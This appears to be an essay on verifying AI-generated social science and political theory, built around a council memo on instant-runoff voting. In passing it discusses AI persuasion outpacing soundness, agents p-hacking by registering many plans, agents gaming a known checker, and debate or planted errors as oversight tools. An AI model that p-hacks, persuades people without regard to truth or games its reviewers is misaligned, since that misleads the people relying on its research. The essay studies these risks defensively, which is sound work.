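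Suppose a method that is sound everywhere passes a test of this sort 80% of the time, a method sound only where checked passes 40% of the time, and an unsound one 5% of the time. If a method has already passed the first set of checks, passing this test raises the probability that it is sound everywhere from 48% to 66%, which is more than any number of further mathematical proofs would raise it. Failing it lowers the probability to 23%. Passing a second, independent test after the first would raise it to 80%.

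Researchers can also turn part of an uncheckable question into a checkable one. Shulman gives the example of a newspaper article that misleads readers without containing a false sentence, perhaps by reporting every crime committed by members of one group. Researchers can test whether the article made readers' beliefs less accurate by asking them about official statistics before and after they read it, even though its fairness sounds like a matter of opinion.

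The answers to other questions become known only later. Shulman suggests asking whether a system with only the data available in 1900 could have forecast quantum mechanics. Doing well on many such questions would show that a method can reason without decisive evidence, which is close to what political theory requires. But there has been only one history, so if developers correct a system's forecast about quantum mechanics, they also change its forecast about nuclear weapons, which is then no longer a fair test. Predictions about the lives of a million workers provide many nearly independent cases, but predictions about recessions or constitutions don't.

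Later events may never settle ethical questions. If a model trained only on texts written before 1750 condemned slavery, that would be impressive, but it would show only that the model had anticipated a later consensus. In an essay on what he calls human-like philosophy, the philosopher Carlsmith points out that people can learn where moral opinion ends up and still ask whether it is right. He thinks ethics may be harder to evaluate than politics or forecasting, because events eventually provide some feedback in those fields.

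### Will philosophy lag behind science?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currencies, sets the starting ratio low. Dai has warned for several years that AI could be "differentially bad at philosophy", meaning worse at it than at other things. Training needs either huge amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, and philosophy offers neither. People also lack a good account of how philosophy makes progress when it does, and Dai calls the search for one metaphilosophy. Dai's earlier essay, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. If that is right, developers have no such method to teach a model, and its success in fields that do have one is weak evidence that it will do philosophy well.

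Dai's second worry is about persuasion. It is often clear within minutes whether an argument has changed someone's mind, so a developer or a political campaign could train a model on that signal. There is no comparable signal for whether the argument was sound. A system could therefore become very good at persuading people of a theory of justice while remaining mediocre at telling good theories from bad ones. Dai thinks defending against such persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades.

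Bentham's Bulldog expects philosophy to move faster than this, because it needs no laboratories and many AI systems could work on it as fast as they can think. Experiments slow research down, but they also stop researchers from building on mistakes. Without them, AI systems could do the equivalent of a century's work on a theory that starts from a false premise.

Some philosophers would also reject Dai's picture of the subject. Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as one science among others, no more different from physics than mathematics is. If he is right, there is less reason to expect a method that works elsewhere to fail in philosophy. The partial transfer from mathematics to open-ended work doesn't perfectly fit either position. Models have recently become better at judging philosophical arguments, but this doesn't refute Dai, whose claim compares AI's progress in philosophy with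 its progress in science. AI could improve at philosophy every year but improve faster at science, leaving people with powerful new technologies and no better idea of how to govern them.

### Carlsmith's reasons for moderate hope

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The essay is about using AI for research on keeping AI safe, but its main distinction applies equally well to social science. Some work can be judged by whether a single number goes up or down. In ordinary science, experiments and mathematics constrain what researchers can believe, though interpreting the results takes judgement. In conceptual research, people can evaluate a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and some kinds of political debate.

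Work counts as ordinary science here if others can check it, whatever kind of thinking it involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it qualifies because others could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A regression on turnout also qualifies, but most arguments about fair representation don't. People have a good record of evaluating ordinary science but a much weaker one with conceptual research, as the long disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest.

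Carlsmith still has several reasons for hope. One is that the immediate goal is to match the best human experts, and philosophers can often recognise work of that quality even when they disagree about the truth. Another is that companies want AI that can judge product designs and business strategies, which also have no answer key, so they have strong incentives to work out how to evaluate such work.

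The most useful reason is that researchers can run experiments on the evaluation itself. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help enables people who missed the mistakes to find them. They could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones with known answers, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems too hard to grade. They could also build a simulated society, ask which policy would work there, and run the simulation to check the answer. Carlsmith expects AI systems to be able to do much of this experimental work before they can be trusted with philosophy.

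Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less hopeful in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that safety research includes many tasks that lack clear criteria and that people judge in systematically flawed ways. AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone could then produce convincing but wrong work, and reviewers would miss the errors because their own judgement has the same flaws. This is a serious problem for tests that measure how well reviewers catch planted mistakes. Experimenters can plant only the kinds of mistake that someone already knows how to recognise, so a good score doesn't show that reviewers would catch an error everyone makes.

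Carlsmith could answer that past errors provide a partial test. Researchers could take beliefs that experts once confidently shared but later evidence overturned, and check whether AI-assisted reviewers without access to that evidence would have doubted them. Dai could reply that those errors came to light in fields where evidence eventually arrived. The same limit applies to the reviewers, since a way of reviewing can be shown to work where answers exist and still fail where they don't. But the experiments would at least show whether performance gets worse as feedback becomes scarcer, and a method whose performance declined slowly would deserve more trust than one whose performance fell sharply.

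### Models that grade their successors

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan that starts from human grading instead of checkable questions. Philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers would use the grades to train systems somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. The graders would reward skill instead of agreement with their own views, so a utilitarian should give high marks to an excellent defence of individual rights.

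The whole argument depends on the premise that people can recognise philosophy that is better than any they could produce. This is plausible for human readers. Many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit, a leading twentieth-century moral philosopher, did outstanding work that they could not have done. But they have had the help of decades of other people's commentary. A grader assessing a new argument from a more capable system has no such help and may be unable to tell a deep idea from an obscure one.

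Judging is not always much easier than writing, as with the council's memo on voting reform. A contradiction in a philosophical argument is easy to see once somebody has pointed it out. But to certify that the argument has no serious flaw, the grader has to search for flaws, which is a large part of doing philosophy. The first AI graders may not be ready for this. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as people did.

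Small biases could grow along the chain. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer to some question, and that answer is strange. Each generation of graders is slightly biased against strange conclusions, so each round of training cuts the odds of reaching this one by a fifth. After ten rounds the odds have fallen from 1 to $0.8^{10}\approx0.11$, which is a chance of just under 10%. In a Forethought podcast, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed how this kind of selection against "weird" moral conclusions could lock in something mediocre. Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the plan needs it to.

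Even graders who judge skill perfectly might not lead to the truth. An ideal defender of Kant's ethics, which forbids treating people merely as means, could be exactly as skilled as an ideal utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people with enough competence in biology can see that evolution is true, and that enough competence in philosophy may likewise let them see that a moral theory is true. But biologists also have fossils and genes, which would persuade even a fairly unskilled biologist. Developers could first try the chain in mathematics, starting with graders who know little and checking the results with a proof checker that the graders can't see. They would have good reason to abandon the chain if it failed there, but would learn only a limited amount about ethics if it succeeded.

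### If values depend on people

So far the question has been whether a method would find the right answer, which assumes there is one. Moral realists think there is, and that it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Others think claims about justice are true only relative to human attitudes, such as what people would value if they were well informed and had thought for long enough.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI would then have an easier job, because we can verify what people would care about in other circumstances. This is right for modest amounts of reflection. A model could predict which voting rule a hundred residents would favour after a weekend of hearing the arguments, and the council could then hold such a weekend and check the prediction. A record of accurate predictions would be direct evidence about what we want to know, which mathematical proofs can never be. The ceiling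 of 0.5 would no longer apply in the same way.

But no experiment can show what people would think after unlimited reflection. Their conclusions may also depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, in which case there might be no single fact to predict. A persuasive model could also predict that residents will come to support a rule and then talk them into it. The prediction would come true without showing anything about what they would have concluded on their own.

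Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that ethics has no objectively correct method. For example, existing moral practice may not determine whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and people with the same starting values could extend them in different ways. In that case, we would want an AI to extend our concepts as we would, even if an equally rational being would extend them differently. A superintelligent system would probably know how people reason about such cases, but it might not be disposed to reason that way itself. Its record in physics would be little evidence that it is, because skill at forecasting doesn't show whose way of reasoning it will adopt on moral questions.

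"Our" way is also ambiguous, because people disagree and may still disagree after long reflection. If their basic values differ, an AI that gives a city one verdict on the fairest voting rule has in effect decided whose values count. It would be more honest to report that one rule fits best if the city cares most about majority support, and another if it cares most about strong first-choice support. What counts as sycophancy changes too. For a realist, tailoring a judgement about justice to the user is a mistake. If the truth depends on the user's own considered values, some tailoring is correct, and the AI is sycophantic when it matches a view that the user would change after a few hours of thought.

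A council can't wait for philosophers to settle which of these views is right, and Bentham's Bulldog notes that nobody can verify whether moral truth depends on attitudes. Many political arguments depend less on the answer than they seem to, because they mix values with factual claims. Shulman recalls that opponents of opening professions to women said women didn't want to enter them, in which case there would have been no need to keep them out. A system that is reliable on facts and logic can expose the flaw in such an argument, whichever view of moral truth is right.

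## How can a particular piece of AI social science or political theory be checked?

Suppose an AI agent has sent the council a memo recommending instant-runoff voting. The memo contains a theorem, a table of turnout figures, a causal claim, some predictions and a judgement about fairness. A different check suits each part. The times in the table of checks are rough estimates of how long a specialist would need.

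| Part of the memo | Check | What it catches | What it misses | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the rule counts votes | Proof or counterexample | Errors of logic | Whether real voters fit the assumptions | Minutes for a small example, days for a long proof |
| Turnout figures | New code from a second model | Coding mistakes and misprints | Bad data or comparisons that both models accept | A few hours to trace mismatches |
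| Conclusion from the figures | Decision rule fixed in advance | Standards that shift after the results | A badly chosen rule | Half a day |
| What will happen in this city | Dated forecast | Overconfidence, over many forecasts | Why the outcome happened | Minutes to write, years to wait |
| Whether the reform causes it | Randomised trial | Other differences between the places compared | Slow adaptation, other settings | Months |
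| Which rule is fairer | Structured criticism | Contradictions and ignored objections | Premises that all the critics share | Up to an hour per objection |

In *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, the political scientist Carlisle Rainey (2026) asks that an analysis be principled (the researcher makes reasonable decisions), implemented (the code carries them out) and documented (others can easily confirm this). Rainey considers AI clearly useful for implementing and documenting an analysis, but doubts that current models are good at defending the assumptions behind a causal claim. The easiest checks are likewise good at testing implementation and documentation, but weak at testing those assumptions.

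### Rebuilding the numbers

The memo's theorem is the easiest part to check, since a councillor can add up the hundred votes in the earlier example and Lean could check a longer proof. But a theorem about honest rankings doesn't cover voters who rank strategically.

The regression is harder to check by eye. Rainey estimates that a typical political science project has between 500 and 2,500 lines of code, and gives examples of errors that people would almost never spot. One paper described a starting assumption with a variance of 2, but the software treated the 2 as a standard deviation, which made the variance 4. In Rainey's experience, an AI model will nearly always find such a mismatch.

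A more thorough check is to have a second model redo the analysis with its own code. The second model should come from another developer, because models tend to prefer their own output. Scott Wallsten's *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (2026) describes such a check on a study of broadband subsidies. Anthropic's Claude assembled the data and ran the regressions, while Wallsten chose the questions and comparison groups and read some of the code. OpenAI's Codex then re-estimated every family of regressions with new code. Of the 563 numbers in the tables, 561 matched, and the other two differed because of rounding errors.

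Codex's check is strong evidence that the code did what Wallsten intended, but much weaker evidence that the programmes had the effects the report describes. Codex checked substantial parts of the data construction against the written methods, but it ran the regressions on the data Claude had assembled and used the same comparison groups. If Claude had recorded the wrong election dates for the voting memo, a second model using the same table would get the same wrong answer. Models from different companies also make many of the same errors.

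Catching mistakes in the data requires going back to the sources. In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, Hall describes giving Claude a 2020 study of postal voting in California, Utah and Washington. Claude reproduced all twelve main coefficients, collected newer election results and drafted an updated paper in under an hour. A doctoral student then compared every line with a replication done entirely by hand and found some mistakes, though Claude's data correlated with the hand-collected data at above 0.99.

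That correlation could miss important errors, because counties differ so much in size and turnout that two datasets can correlate almost perfectly while disagreeing about when one county adopted postal voting. A wrong adoption date could change the estimated effect more than a hundred small errors in the vote counts. The audit was valuable because the student compared individual lines, which must have taken far longer than the hour Claude took.

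Sometimes a model also creates the data, for instance by labeling campaign speeches as hostile or not. Rerunning the regression doesn't check whether those labels are right. Ludwig and Mullainathan explain that researchers need a small validation sample, because otherwise the choice of model or prompt can greatly change the final estimate. Suppose a model labels 30% of 2,000 speeches hostile. People then read a random 200 and label 44 of them hostile, while the model labeled 60 of the same 200 hostile. The model overstated hostility by 16 speeches in 200, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 22%. At three minutes a speech, the reading takes ten hours.

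Self-correction also helps with code. In *AI is writing more research code*, Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) cite a test in which letting agents run and revise their code raised the share of correct results on econometric tasks from 79% to 97%. But when they tested agents themselves at the World Bank, the agents wrote complex code and left the reasons for their analytical decisions unclear.

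### A rule written before the results

For the turnout question, the council could decide in advance what evidence the agent needs before reporting in the memo that the reform raises turnout. For example, it could require an estimated effect of at least two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, after leaving out cities that also moved their election date. This would prevent the agent from choosing a lenient standard after seeing the estimates. Whoever writes the rule must know that election dates matter, because a rule that ignored them would let the agent credit the reform with the effect of a changed election date.

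The rule is useful only if someone compares it with the finished memo, because an agent's verdict can depart from its estimates and its plan. Human readers rarely make this comparison. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registered plan in the previous two years.

Their tool, RegCheck, automates part of the comparison between a study's plan and the paper. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. A program splits both documents into short passages and finds the ones closest in meaning to each item. A language model then labels each item as a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence, with quotations that the user can check. By default it processes each item separately, so that a mistake about the hypotheses doesn't affect the result for the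 statistics.

The plan for a diabetes trial might list the average change in blood sugar as the main outcome, but the paper might instead report the share of patients who fell below a threshold. The memo could make a similar switch from the average change in turnout to the share of cities where turnout rose. In the earlier example of five cities, turnout rose by one point on average but went up in only one city.

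Cummins and colleagues have no formal accuracy figures for RegCheck yet. They warn that it can miss real deviations and flag harmless ones, though in informal use it has often caught changes that team members had missed. Accuracy is hard to measure because researchers disagree about what counts as a deviation, so the team plans to test whether RegCheck agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. They also plan to try it on artificial papers with planted inconsistencies. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) considers the same use of AI in economics, where preregistrations are called pre-analysis plans.

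Even a perfect audit couldn't detect departures from a plan as vague as "examine turnout". Cummins and colleagues cite several studies that found plans too vague to check properly, including *Pre-Analysis Plans* (2021), which analysed 195 early plans. An audit would also miss studies that never appear. BITSS's *Research-grade AI* reports that of more than 5,000 hypotheses registered with the American Economic Association, researchers could trace only 42% to public results eight or nine years later. An AI agent could make this worse by registering twenty plans in an afternoon and publishing only the one that worked, so a reader needs to know how many plans there were.

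Studies also change for good reasons, and Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, shows one way to handle this. Language models read the acknowledgments of 11,718 economics working papers to see whether fewer authors were thanking research assistants. Wallsten froze the protocol on October 15, 2026, before the models had coded any papers, and logged 40 later amendments, noting the date of each and what he had seen by then. The most striking result is that only 2 of 28 methods papers from 2026 thanked an assistant. Wallsten states that he found this by looking through every category after the fact, so readers know to discount it.

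A full log of an agent's work can be too long for anyone to read, while journals now ask only whether authors used AI. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes a short record, kept during the work, of which choices AI shaped. For studies that use a model to measure something, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests the stricter step of registering the analysis for a model that hasn't come out yet, so that researchers can't try many prompts on it first.

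### Forecasts with a date

A forecast is checkable if it has a deadline, a probability and a question with a clear answer. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the memo gives an 80% chance that turnout will exceed 40% at the first election under the new rule, and a 30% chance that the council will repeal the rule within four years. If turnout reaches 43% and the rule survives, the score is

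$$\frac{(0.8-1)^2+(0.3-0)^2}{2}=\frac{0.04+0.09}{2}=0.065$$

A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is $q$, a forecaster who states $p$ can expect a score of

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

Nobody can reduce the first part, and the second is zero only when $p=q$. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 95% can expect about 0.27. But on a single question, the forecaster who says 95% gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The memo's two forecasts are therefore almost no evidence of the agent's skill, and a useful record needs dozens or hundreds of forecasts.

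AI systems already have such records. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, and the best model scored 0.101, which is 0.020 worse. By the formula above, a forecaster who knew every true chance would do that much worse by misstating each one by 14 percentage points.

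Hall, writing in a series funded by OpenAI, reports that a system from the investment firm Bridgewater has since matched superforecasters. Several agents research each question separately, another reconciles their answers, and a statistical step corrects for known biases. According to Bridgewater's technical report, the system's forecasts were less accurate than prices on busy prediction markets, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone.

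For questions like those in the tournaments, a council has little reason to prefer a human forecaster to the best AI systems. That may not hold for a reform in one city, because less information is available. Hall also found fully autonomous agents of little use on the night of the Texas primaries in March 2026. Their reasoning about the markets was plausible, but no one could act on it. Hall and a colleague made a profit that night with their own statistical model on a dashboard that Claude had built, though one night's trading is weak evidence either way.

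The council can shorten the wait by asking the agent to forecast early signs, such as the number of candidates or the share of spoiled ballots at the first election. It could also ask for forecasts about other cities that have already decided to switch, and check how accurate those are before relying on the forecast for its own city.

### Predicting experiments and running them

If a model's account of how people react to a policy is right, the model should be able to predict the results of an experiment it has not seen. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way on 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects in representative samples of Americans totaling more than 105,000 participants. They had GPT-4 predict how people with various backgrounds would respond to each version of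 an experiment's materials, averaged the predictions for each version, and took the difference between the averages as the predicted effect.

The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. For studies that were still unpublished and could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90, so memorized results are unlikely to explain the model's accuracy.

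GPT-4 was worse at predicting the size of the effects, and tended to overstate it. Correlation doesn't measure this error. If three treatments raise support for a reform by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1, even though each prediction is double the true effect. A council that relied on such predictions to decide whether a benefit was worth its cost would be badly misled. The predictions were also less accurate for field experiments, which measure what people do, than for surveys. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better, but any new test needs the same safeguard against leaked results.

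In practice, the council could record a model's prediction before running a small experiment of its own. It could give residents mock ballots, assign the old or new design at random, and count the spoiled ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02\times0.98+0.04\times0.96)}{(0.04-0.02)^2}\approx 1{,}140$$

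people in each group. That is affordable, and it tests one of the memo's claims directly.

The effect on turnout needs a much larger trial, because whole towns have to use one rule or the other. If changes in turnout between elections have a standard deviation of 5 points across towns, a similar calculation shows that detecting a 2-point effect would take about 98 towns in each group. Nearly 200 towns would have to let a lottery decide when they adopt the reform. The lottery would deal with the problem of election dates by making towns that had moved theirs about equally common in both groups. But the trial would mostly measure first reactions, and parties might take several elections to adapt.

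### Debate before a less informed judge

Councillors can't check every claim themselves, but they may be able to follow a debate between two models that can. One model defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for flaws.

Experiments usually test this with questions about a long story that only the debaters can read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers, and a tool marked whether their quotations came from the story. Model judges were right 48% of the time when they saw only the question and 76% after reading a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%.

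Other experiments were less encouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed judges arguments written by people, and the judges did about as well without them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than having one model argue for an answer that might be wrong. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't, but that comparison gave mixed results when everyone had the same information.

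This pattern suggests that debate is more promising for the parts of the memo that a judge can check directly. If the memo claims that the new rule raised turnout, an opponent can point to the column showing that the same cities moved their election dates, and a councillor can check that column in perhaps half an hour. Debate is less promising when the judge would need training to follow the decisive step, or when both debaters share a false assumption and neither attacks it.

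On the question of fairness, everyone has the same information, and no quotation can show that one side is right. All these experiments also measured the judges' accuracy against an answer key, so they can't show how often a judge would pick the right side on a question of justice. The council can still use a debate about fairness to find objections, if it doesn't assume the winner is right.

### Criticising the value judgement

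Fluent prose can hide gaps in an argument, so a critic should begin by writing out the memo's case for fairness as separate steps:

1. A fair rule elects a candidate whom a majority supports.
2. Under plurality, a candidate can win with 40% of the vote.
3. Under instant runoff, the winner has a majority in the final round.
4. Instant runoff is therefore fairer.

The second step is clearly true. The third is true only of the ballots that still rank someone in the final round, and the council can count how many usually don't. The more serious problem is that "majority" changes meaning during the argument. In the example of a hundred voters, A wins the final round by 65 to 35, but 60 of those voters prefer B, who was eliminated earlier, to A. A therefore has a majority over the last remaining rival, but not over every other candidate.

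A defender of the memo could answer that only the final round matters, but would then have to explain why the order in which candidates drop out should decide whose majority counts. Or the defender could stop appealing to majorities and argue that a mayor needs many first-choice votes. Either reply improves the memo because the council can now see which value it would be choosing, though the criticism doesn't show which rule is fairer.

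This kind of work is slow. The discussions that Cooper and colleagues held to check their experts' ratings took 34 to 58 minutes of expert time per objection. Models can suggest objections far faster, but they accept too many bad ones, so people still have to sort them. The critics should also disagree among themselves, because a panel whose members all think majority rule is the point of elections would never question the first step.

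The opinion of a single friendly reader is much weaker evidence. Hall reports that the political philosopher Yascha Mounk had Claude write a political theory paper in under two hours, with one round of feedback on each section, and judged that a serious journal could publish it after minor revisions. But Mounk had guided the paper and knew that Claude wrote it. It would be more informative to send the paper unsigned to theorists who reject its conclusion and ask them to identify the weakest step in its argument.

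### Reversing the political direction

A tester can also check whether the memo's standards depend on which party benefits. Suppose the data show that under instant runoff the Blue Party would have won two fewer seats and the Green Party two more. The tester swaps the party names throughout the data and asks the agent for a new memo. If the agent calls the shift a modest correction in the first memo and a serious distortion in the second, it is applying different standards to the two parties.

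The names should be invented or neutral, because real parties differ in ways that can justify different conclusions. For example, a change may in fact affect one real party's voters more. The test also has to allow for chance, since agents give different answers to the same prompt. If 14 of 20 memos recommend the reform with the original names and 7 of 20 with the names exchanged, a gap at least that large would arise about 6% of the time even if the names had no effect. Generating 40 memos costs little, but someone has to read the conclusions, preferably without knowing which version each came from.

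Passing this test rules out only one kind of bias. An agent that favours every proposed reform, or always prefers large parties to small ones, would still pass.

### Testing the checkers

Since people can't read everything, models will do much of the checking, and they need testing too. The most direct method is to plant errors, so that the right answer is known in advance. An expert alters a sound analysis, for example by reversing a sign, dropping a control variable or misreporting a confidence interval, and sees whether the checker finds the error.

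Known errors also make it possible to measure progress in error detection. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models detect errors in policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. The best models available about 18 months later, in February 2026, found about 83%, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

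The 99% figure applies to papers with one error each, and detection got worse when a paper had several. The models' stated confidence was too poorly calibrated to show when a human could safely skip the review. The test also covers only the categories of error on its list, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim is complete, so a model could find every sign error and still accept an unsuitable measure of polarisation.

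False alarms also matter, because they waste the expert's time. Suppose a memo makes 100 checkable claims, two of them wrong, and a checker catches both but also flags 10% of the correct ones. The expert then has to investigate about 12 flags, about 10 of which are false alarms.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors and 8 real ones. The detection rate is 80%, so there were probably about $8/0.8=10$ real errors in total, and about two remain. This works only if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Subtle mistakes in reasoning are usually harder to find, so the estimate is better suited to code than to arguments about justice.

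Authors who know which checks to expect will prepare for them. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) predicts that journals will at first accept fewer papers, because AI reviewers will find real problems that people missed. Authors will then build robustness tests into their research from the start. Much of that would be an improvement, but an agent that has learned to satisfy one checker may produce the kinds of error that checker overlooks. Changing the planted errors from time to time makes this harder.

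If a second model checks the first and a third checks the second, the question of trust never ends. *AI All The Way Down* describes this regress and warns that people may soon be unable to evaluate AI research as fast as machines produce it. But people don't need to evaluate all of it. If an expert examines 59 randomly chosen papers that a checker has passed and finds no serious errors, the true error rate among passed papers is probably below 5%, because at a rate of 5% the chance of such a clean sample would be only

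$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$$

An expert who spends two hours on each paper can check a sample of 59 in about 118 hours. Reading all 1,000 papers that Yanagizawa-Drott's project generated in early 2026 would take 2,000 hours. The sample has to be random, and the expert has to be able to recognise a serious error. That second assumption is much safer for a regression than for an argument about which voting rule is fair.
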